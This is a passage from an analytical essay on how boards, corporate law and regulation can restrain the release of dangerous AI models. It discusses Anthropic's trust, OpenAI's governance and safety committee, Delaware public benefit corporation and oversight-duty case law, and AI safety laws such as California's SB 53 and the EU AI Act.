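The structure may still have encouraged some of these mistakes. Microsoft learned of the removal only moments before the announcement. Directors who owed their seats to Microsoft would almost certainly have consulted it first and learned how strongly it objected. Directors who need nobody's permission get less practice at persuading people, and may not notice that they lack support until they have acted. They can reduce that problem by consulting widely without giving investors a vote, but when they distrust the chief executive, the need for secrecy limits whom they can consult.

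### The attraction of a kill switch

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large majority of stockholders could end the Trust. They expect that threat to restrain the trustees and their directors without anyone having to use it. They also describe Anthropic's charter from before the share offering, which could require certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. The Trust's four directors were only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not approve those matters alone. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, but the possible reasons they list include the company's youth and the people involved.

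They acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they think investors would probably leave it alone "when humanity is actually at risk" and use it when directors were being unreasonable. That works well if everyone can tell the two situations apart. When the risk is disputed, investors who think it tiny will find a costly delay unreasonable, even if the directors are right to think it serious. The switch is therefore least reliable when independent directors would matter most.

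Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino reports that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a guardian structure at their new companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Both had seen OpenAI's crisis from the inside, so their choice may reflect doubts about the structure. But founders have other reasons to avoid sharing power, and Fried told Gioino that seeking a trust's approval can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

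In a footnote, Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether it is good for society that OpenAI has guardians whom investors cannot remove. They write that such directors might do too little, too much or just the right amount, and that the arrangement could work indefinitely. Their warning to investors is much firmer, because investors bear the cost of a mistaken intervention. Someone who owns no stock might reasonably accept a higher chance of another failed dismissal for a better chance that somebody could stop a dangerous model.

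## The case for public law over company boards

Some critics would give legislators, regulators and courts the power to stop a dangerous model, because the people at risk can vote for a government but not for a company's board. These critics think no board should make the final decision about a danger to the public, however good its directors are.

### Two former directors and a former judge

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley took this position after their attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI failed. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, they stood by their vote to remove him but argued that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves, Business Insider reported. That September, Toner wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

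Most of Toner's testimony does not depend on what happened in 2023, though directors who lost a fight have a reason to blame the system rather than their own preparation. She told the senators that without an agreed way to measure a model's dangers, even a conscientious company does not know how much testing is enough, while competitors and investors give it reasons to hurry. At some companies, she said, the launch date therefore determines how much safety work gets done, and she asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

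Toner proposed fairly mild remedies. She wanted developers to disclose their safety tests and incidents, independent auditors to check them, and employees to have legal protection when they report a danger. None of these measures would let an official cancel a release, though she also wanted Congress to prepare stronger powers for later.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, points out that companies profited from tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids while other people bore much of the damage. Companies pay out profits all the time, he argues, and stockholders keep the money even if the company never makes up for the harm. He therefore rejects as nonsense some legal scholars' description of stockholders as last in line, earning a profit only after the company has met its obligations to everyone else.

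He compares business to a soccer match with a bad referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive. Replacing a few players with more honest ones would not help much, and mission-appointed directors have the same problem if nobody enforces rules on their companies' competitors.

Strine would begin with strict liability. Victims would have to show that an AI system harmed them, but not that the company had been careless. The company could not defend itself by saying it didn't understand its own system. Courts might later excuse companies that could prove they had taken proper care. If the company could not pay, victims could seek payment from its parent companies and, finally, its investors.

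Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A catastrophe could cost far more than the whole company is worth, and directors thinking only of stockholders would still ignore any damages beyond that amount. Making investors pay would cover some of the difference, but courts would struggle to collect from millions of them, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe that killed everyone. For the worst outcomes, public law therefore has to take effect before a company releases an AI system.

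### The argument from competition

A board has authority only over its own company. If it holds back a model, a rival may sell a similar one to the same customers. The cautious company would then lose money, and the public would be in much the same danger. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" companies to rush for the profits that "guarded" ones give up. They write that having mission-appointed directors at one or two companies will probably do society little good unless such directors spread through the whole industry.

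Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If its developer holds it back, there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous one. Holding the model back then lowers the risk only from 0.1% to 0.09%. If the rival is less careful and its model has a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe, holding back the first model raises the risk to 0.108%.

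The calculation assumes that the rival releases its model only because the first company held back. Rivals often release their models anyway, and then the effect of holding back depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model, so withholding a second one changes little. But each system that might escape human control is a separate chance of disaster, and a company that declines to build one removes that chance whatever its rivals do. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

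Anthropic accepts much of the argument. It warns investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but wants the whole industry to take any further steps together.

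The company had said something similar in a June blog post. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Fudan University summarizes what appears to be the same document as arguing that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

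Competition had already changed Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. The 2023 version promised not to train more capable models unless adequate protections were in place. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and will now pause only if it is leading the field and the catastrophic risk is material. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the old commitment was untenable while less careful laboratories kept going.

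Anthropic slowed down a little on its own after its share offering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate comes from a model of the industry, but it is roughly what we would expect if the argument from competition is right.

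### What one company's restraint can do

Holding back may achieve more than this if other companies copy it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects the practices of leading developers to become a benchmark for the industry. Safety frameworks spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published one in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own, and Toner recommended the approach to Congress. California then made such policies compulsory for the largest developers. The practice of publishing policies has outlasted Anthropic's promise to stop development, which the company withdrew.

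A board that holds back a model can also give regulators evidence by publishing the test results behind its decision. Officials then learn of a danger they might not have found themselves, and they can ask rivals to run the same tests. Even a short delay helps if people use the time well. By releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, Anthropic gave them a chance to repair their software before similar hacking tools became common. But a warning about a rival's model is of little use unless somebody, usually a government, has the power to act on it.

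### A legally required safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose strengthening boards by amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee of directors. They model it on the audit committee, which oversees a public company's accounts.

The committee's three members would be AI safety experts independent of the company, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and private companies. The venture capital industry's trade association could keep a list of candidates. The members would monitor the risks with help from inside and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen concede that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

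The proposal addresses part of the argument from competition, because rival startups would bear the same burden. It would also put safety expertise on the board itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only try to do so through their appointments. However, Fan and Nguyen do not give the committee power to stop a release. The full board could reject its advice, and investors or founders usually choose most of that board. The three experts might also disagree about a contested risk. And Fan and Nguyen describe the committee as working for the benefit of shareholders, which does not address harm to everyone else.

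Companies could also avoid the rule by incorporating in a state without it. A Delaware law would not have covered xAI, which incorporated in Nevada. The proposal would not cover Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft, because they are not startups.

Strine also recommends a board committee for the risks in a company's main business, but he is less keen on independence. He thinks American boards value independence so highly that they lack people with current knowledge of their industry. This is a serious problem in AI, where many of the people who know most about a new model work for a developer or own stock in one.

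### What the rules demand in late 2026

Current laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at the largest developers. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance.

| Rule | Who must be told what | Directors' role | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
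| SB 53 | The public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. California's emergency services office: serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Directors and officers must receive employees' anonymous safety reports, and the company's responses, every quarter | $1 million per violation | Since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The public: a framework and model reports. A new state office: safety incidents within 72 hours | No named duty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 1, 2027 |
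| EU code | The EU's AI Office: a framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A board committee or another independent body should oversee the risks | None under the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers have 24 hours to alert the authorities when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state attorney general can sue a developer that violates its own framework. But each developer writes its own framework, and can limit its obligations under it by promising little.

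SB 53's quarterly reports might have helped OpenAI's old board, which depended on screenshots from one executive. But the law does not say what directors should do with the reports, and its fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban, so the state will require developers to describe their precautions but will not forbid dangerous releases.

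OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which leaves the first decision with the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to overrule a company's board within the EU, because the AI Act lets it order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The fines are also large enough to matter. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3% of it would be about $2 billion.

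Apart from OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, public enforcement in the United States has relied on older consumer laws. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers under California's laws against unfair business practices, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

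### Why governments may do no better

Regulators have the same problem as part-time directors, because they learn about the models from the people they are supposed to supervise. Ball argues that officials in a technical field find it hard not to defer to companies' expertise, even when nobody is corrupt. Lobbies for doctors, lawyers and teachers could also press a central regulator to hold back AI products that compete with them. Congress might also underfund the agency, as Ball thinks it has done with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips.

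Governments' lack of knowledge may be easier to fix than the politics. Ball acknowledges that, by most accounts, the American and British governments had staffed their AI safety institutes well.

Ball proposes instead that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is nearly the reverse of Strine's plan, since it offers companies less liability in return for more supervision. It might produce better inspectors, but a developer that disliked inspection could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

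Legislation is also slow. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after legislators passed it, while OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in a day. Ball notes that some rules based on the computing power used to train a model did not account for "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from later training. SB 53 deals with this partly by counting the later training as well. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report on their most powerful models, but Fan and Nguyen found that no agency had put disclosure rules in place before President Trump rescinded the order.

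National laws also apply only within a country's borders, so the argument from competition applies to countries as well as companies. Strine wants the United States, the EU and other wealthy democracies to cooperate, since a dangerous system can do harm anywhere. Toner told senators in 2024 that China was far from overtaking the United States. Chinese developers are still behind in late 2026, but only by some months, which limits how long the United States could delay development without their agreement.

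Governments may also side with the companies that want fewer rules. Strine warns that American corporations can spend heavily to influence the officials who regulate them. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation when California considered SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because of such arguments. Lawfare responds that companies asking for self-regulation should first protect their internal overseers from the profit motive and from ordinary management.

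Sometimes the government wants less restraint than the company does. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the filing lists Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors. If the government had had the final say, Anthropic would have had to drop those limits, whether or not they were wise. Fried and Reiter have doubts about mission-appointed directors, but they see a possible benefit in having them because the government has limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

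## What the law lets directors give up for safety

Existing safety laws leave most decisions about a dangerous model to the company that built it, so corporate law matters a great deal. It nearly always lets directors give up profit for safety, but almost never requires them to. States write most American corporate law, and Delaware's matters most here because both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated there.

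### A costly delay at an ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to raise its long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider the public's interests only when doing so serves that end. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, restated this rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

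Courts seldom enforce the duty against a cautious board, because they usually apply a much looser test, the business judgment rule. Under that rule, courts do not second-guess directors who were informed, free of conflicts and acting in good faith. A stockholder who accuses directors of carelessness has to show gross negligence, which in this setting means something close to recklessness.

In the earlier invented example, a director who cares only about stockholders should release the model despite its 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Directors who hold it back do not have to defend their decision on those figures in court. They may believe that the risk is above 0.5%, in which case a release would hurt stockholders on average too. They may also expect an accident to bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in 2018 and 2019, cost the company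 and its investors billions of dollars, as Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn noted in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). When experts disagree about a danger, it is hard to prove that directors were irrational to take it seriously.

The business judgment rule also protects a board that dismisses its chief executive. In April 2026 another Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, ruled for three directors of the supermarket chain Market Basket who had suspended and then dismissed Arthur Demoulas. Laster found that they had "rationally concluded" that Demoulas's behavior, including his long resistance to board oversight, threatened the company. Andrew Liazos, one of Demoulas's lawyers, said in *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court’s backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026) that the legal team had expected the case to be hard to win because of the rule. OpenAI's directors gave a similar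 reason for removing Altman, and no court ruled against them.

Directors are at greater legal risk if they admit to working against stockholders' interests. In a 2010 Delaware case, eBay, a minority owner of the classified-ads site Craigslist, challenged a takeover defense that Craigslist's directors had adopted to protect the site's culture of community service. The court struck down the defense because directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for stockholders. Directors of an ordinary AI company are therefore safer explaining a delay as good for the company in the long run, provided they believe it. Directors also lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they have a conflict of interest. If most of them owned stock in a competitor that would gain from the delay, a judge could make them prove that the decision was fair.

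The duty to put stockholders' money first is strictest when directors sell control of an ordinary company. Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics maker Revlon, they have had to seek the best value reasonably available, and judges ask whether they acted reasonably in doing so. If a careless developer offered $100 billion for an AI company and a careful one offered $90 billion, stockholders would have a strong case against directors who chose the careful buyer for the public's sake. Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, explains in an article quoted by Cook that a board in this position may not consider which bidder would be the more responsible owner.

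### The balance at a public benefit corporation

Delaware first allowed public benefit corporations in 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit, and section 365 makes this the directors' job. The test for meeting this duty is lenient. Under section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook interprets the last condition as a ban on waste, which in Delaware usually means a deal in which the company gets nothing in return.

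In the invented example, the model's expected harm to the world is greater than what it would earn. A board could hold the model back for that reason, or release it because users would benefit or because the board doubted the 0.1% estimate. Either decision would probably pass the test. A dispute among experts makes either one easier to defend, since the board can point to sensible people who would have approved.

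PBC status mainly affects what directors can admit, and it would have helped the Craigslist directors. Directors of a PBC can say openly that a delay will cost stockholders money, even in the long run, and that they chose it to protect the public.

Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei's shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, would therefore not normally disqualify him from voting on a release. The same provision limits the damages stockholders can win. Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages unless they were disloyal or acted in bad faith. For the purpose of that excuse, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests is not considered disloyal or in bad faith, unless the charter provides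 otherwise.

### The first ruling on the balance

No court had interpreted these duties until July 29, 2026, when Cook decided a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds offered it $20 million. They already owned about a quarter of its stock, and it owed them nearly $109 million. In return, they wanted to convert their old loans into stock at $2.04 a share, which they later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

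Three directors with no stake in the deal hired their own advisers, looked for other offers and then approved it. Stockholders with more than half the stock had asked for a vote but did not get one. Some of them sued, saying the directors should have searched harder for a better price.

Cook dismissed the suit. He held that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the best price in a sale of control, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests too. On this reading, Anthropic's directors could accept the careful buyer's $90 billion. Cook left open whether a judge should still check that directors balanced those interests reasonably when they sell control, since the stockholders would have lost either way. They had conceded that the three directors were disinterested, and their complaint about the price concerned only one of the three interests that directors must balance.

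The stockholders argued in a later brief that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, but they had left this out of the complaint and had no facts to support it. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on what would count as a failure to balance, and it did not concern safety. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith if directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests, though section 365(c) might block even that claim.

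In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), Amy Simmerman, a lawyer who helped design Anthropic's Trust, and two colleagues conclude that a PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is informed, disinterested and has a rational purpose. Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, worked on Anthropic's share offering, so it has clients who would benefit from this conclusion, but Cook's opinion supports it. The same flexibility also protects a board that releases a model other people consider dangerous.

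### Who can sue

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone who fears a new model or has been hurt by it therefore cannot sue under these provisions. An injured person may have a claim against the company under ordinary accident law, but that claim would be for compensation and would not require directors to weigh the public's safety. The Delaware Code also gives the state attorney general no special role in enforcing the duty.

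Under Section 367, even stockholders must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's offering made this threshold much easier to meet. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so only very large investors or groups of them could have sued. After the listing, the threshold became $2 million. At the offer price of $83, that is

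$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,096.4,

or 24,097 shares. Stockholders may pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. The number of shares depends on the price on the day they sue. It would be 20,000 at $100 a share and 40,000 at $50.

A campaign group could therefore gain the right to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public by buying $2 million of stock. It would have to buy the stock before the decision it objected to, because Delaware generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned stock at the time. It would then have to show that the directors failed the lenient test in section 365(b), and any damages would go to the company. Investors who thought the directors too cautious could sue under the same section and would have more to gain, because a faster release might raise the value of their stock.

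### The duty of oversight

The law comes closest to requiring directors to attend to safety through the duty of oversight. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors to refer patients to it. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and must respond to the clear warnings, or "red flags", it brings them.

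William Allen, the judge in that case, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). Stockholders have to show that directors knowingly neglected their duty, not just that they were careless or reckless. The claim also belongs to the company, so before stockholders can pursue it, they usually have to persuade a judge that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue its own members.

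For two decades these suits nearly always failed at the start. That changed in 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* and let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so safe food was essential to its survival. Yet the suit alleged that its board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about the subject, and that managers received worrying reports but passed on only some favorable ones. The company's compliance with food regulations didn't help the directors, because it was management's work and wasn't evidence of what the board had done.

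The case went to trial in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, even though their testimony raised doubts about how warnings had reached them. It also called the trial the first of its kind. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors had gone to trial in July 2025, as a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog notes, but the parties settled almost immediately.

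Two suits against Boeing's directors show most clearly what the duty requires. Zurn decided the first in 2021 and the second in August 2026. The second began after January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts.

| | Before the crashes of 2018 and 2019 | Before the door-plug accident of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for airplane safety | None | Two, one of them made up of independent directors, many with technical or safety experience |
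| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | On the agenda every time |
| Reports from managers | When the chief executive chose, and mostly reassuring | Regular, including bad news |
| Harm | Everyone on board both planes died | Eight minor injuries |
| Result of the suit | Went ahead, then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra | Dismissed |

Boeing still had safety problems under the second board. After the accident, regulators found 97 alleged breaches of their rules, and the directors had been reading reports for years about inexperienced workers, defective parts and missing records. The stockholders argued that these reports were red flags. Zurn replied that they might equally show that the reporting system was working, and that the business judgment rule should protect directors' decisions about how to respond to a risk.

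Yim, Cohen and Weiden see the decision as a return to the older, stricter view of such suits (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley also stress how much freedom the decision leaves to directors who act in good faith (*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). Their firm represented Boeing, but the two accounts agree on what the judge decided.

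Directors face more legal risk when they know that the company is breaking the law. In September 2025 another Delaware judge refused to dismiss a stockholder's claim against directors of Regions Bank, according to Weinstein, Richter and Ranga in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. The stockholder wanted to recover from the directors $191 million that the company had paid out. They had allegedly let illegal practices continue for a year and a half while they looked for other revenue to replace the profits.

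### Whether the duty reaches a disputed AI risk

Suppose a company's safety researchers tell the board that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but outside experts disagree. Nobody has been hurt, and releasing the model would be legal. The directors spend an afternoon hearing both sides and approve the release.

A suit over this decision would almost certainly fail. The reporting system worked, because the warning reached the board. Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, as Yim and colleagues summarize it, a warning is a red flag only if it makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it shows a conscious disregard of duty. A warning that good experts reject is unlikely to be that clear. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) lists other signs from which judges infer bad faith, including how central the risk is to the business and how clear the broken legal obligation was. Here the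 risk is central, but no legal obligation was broken. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* describes a case in which the court held that the duty does not cover risky business decisions that turn out badly.

The suit would be stronger if the board had no way of hearing about dangerous models. A company that describes its own technology as a possible threat to humanity could hardly deny that safety is as important to it as food safety was to Blue Bell. But the duty described in *Marchand* concerns a company's central *compliance* risks (quoted in *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), and Zurn pointed out in 2021 that regulators already governed airplane safety. A danger that no law addresses may fall outside the duty. However, Nelles and colleagues say that directors may also be liable for consciously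 ignoring clear warnings of a serious disaster for the company. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

The new AI safety statutes probably widen the duty. California can now penalize a large developer for violating its own safety framework. If directors learned that the company was skipping tests promised in its framework, that would be a breach of law, as at Regions Bank, and they could not treat it as an ordinary business risk. They would still have no duty to stop a dangerous model that had passed every promised test.

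Stockholders also sue over losses to the company, so they normally have to wait until something has gone wrong. The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing faced claims only after people had died. Such suits may encourage other boards to be careful, but they come too late to prevent the catastrophe that prompted them, and the company may have nothing left to recover.

### Recent changes in Delaware

In 2025 Delaware made it harder to sue directors. A new safe harbor protects many transactions in which a director or officer has a conflict of interest, if informed, disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. The state's Supreme Court has upheld it. Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower suit on this ground too. The safe harbor has little bearing on a simple decision to release or delay a model, where directors already have plenty of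 protection. It could matter if a release were part of a deal with a company that an executive partly owned.

The same legislation narrowed the company records that stockholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. This makes oversight claims harder to bring, because outsiders can't otherwise find out what directors knew. Zurn's 2021 opinion relied partly on directors' emails. In one, written days after the second crash, a director proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality, which helped show that the directors knew what they had neglected. Stockholders would find it harder to get such an email today, but they can still get minutes, which will show if a board never discussed safety.

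Delaware has an incentive to keep its law friendly to directors because companies can move to Nevada or Texas. In *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), Mayer Brown lawyer Frank Favia said that a ruling for Blue Bell's directors could give Delaware an advantage over those states, while a ruling for the stockholders might have the opposite effect.

### Nonprofit boards

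A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, not to stockholders, and they may give up any amount of profit that the purpose requires. In 2023, Toner told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit board could at least consider that choice. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have had to weigh the stockholders' losses too, and an ordinary company's directors could hardly have defended it.

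A charitable purpose can also oblige directors to be careful. If a nonprofit exists to make AI benefit humanity, its directors would betray that purpose by approving a model they believed would do more harm than good. The obligation is weaker when the risk is disputed, because directors who honestly agree with the optimists are still pursuing the mission, and courts generally defer to nonprofit directors about as much as to other directors. Some charitable purposes, such as Hershey's, even favor profit.

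State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and members of the public generally cannot sue in their place. An attorney general can act without owning stock or waiting for the company to lose money. But attorneys general are politicians with many other responsibilities, and they can choose not to act. They may have more influence when a charity needs their approval, as OpenAI's nonprofit did for its restructuring in 2025, because they can then ask for conditions the law would not have imposed.

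Section 363 of Delaware's corporation law also bars a nonprofit without stockholders from merging with a PBC. This blocks one way a charity's assets could pass to investors, but a nonprofit can still own part of a PBC, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

### Limits that only look legal

The law usually allows directors to accept a costly delay for safety. Outside a sale of control, directors of an ordinary company mainly have to avoid conflicts of interest, inform themselves and aim to serve the stockholders' long-term interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not need to justify the delay by those interests.

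Such a director probably fears losing the seat, or seeing investors refuse to fund the company. Stockholders may vote for new directors because they dislike a delay, but that does not make the delay illegal. A company that has promised a customer a new model by a certain date may owe damages if it holds the model back, but its directors can still choose to delay and pay the damages.

The law is stricter about what companies tell investors. Yim and colleagues report that Boeing still faces a separate federal suit over its statements about safety after the door-plug accident. The judge refused to dismiss it, although an appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the plaintiffs could not yet sue as a class. Anthropic became exposed to the same kind of suit when it sold shares to the public in November. Its directors may lawfully accept a disputed risk, but the company may not mislead investors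 about how it handles that risk.

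## Whether OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release

Most AI companies' boards could lawfully hold back a dangerous model, but OpenAI is one of the few companies known to have a procedure for doing so. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release without dismissing the chief executive. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally requested a delay, but the models and the reasons are not public. It is also unclear what the committee did in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk.

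### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

When OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, it dropped the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the deal also settled an investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and that some experts and advocates still had concerns. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but still contrary to its charitable mission.

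The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the exact terms. Five of them bear on a release:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' money "or any other interest".
- The committee gets an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a contract between the Foundation and the company.
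- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets the company's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives everything its board is given about AI safety.
- The company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

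The rule about considering only the mission applies to directors, but executives make most release decisions. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, and the memorandum leaves unclear whether the rule covers him when he approves a model in his role as chief executive. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security". The contract behind the approval right may define the term, but OpenAI has not published it.

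The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if California and the Foundation both agree in writing. The Foundation controls the company for as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so other stockholders may have some say in removals.

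The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. It must also give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the attorney general time to go to court.

### How a model reaches release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still applied when Astra came out. It covers AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test each major model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

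The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. It can recommend approving the release, running more tests or adding protections, according to OpenAI, but it cannot itself block a model. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or a designated alternative then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee comes last, and the framework gives it only "oversight" of leadership's decisions. The memorandum confirms that the committee can halt a release, but Not For Private Gain points out that the framework does not mention this power.

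If each model needs the committee's approval, executives must wait for its answer, whereas a committee that may only object can stop a model only if it learns of a problem in time. The words "effective approval right" suggest that approval is required. So does the testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had asked for data before a "final review".

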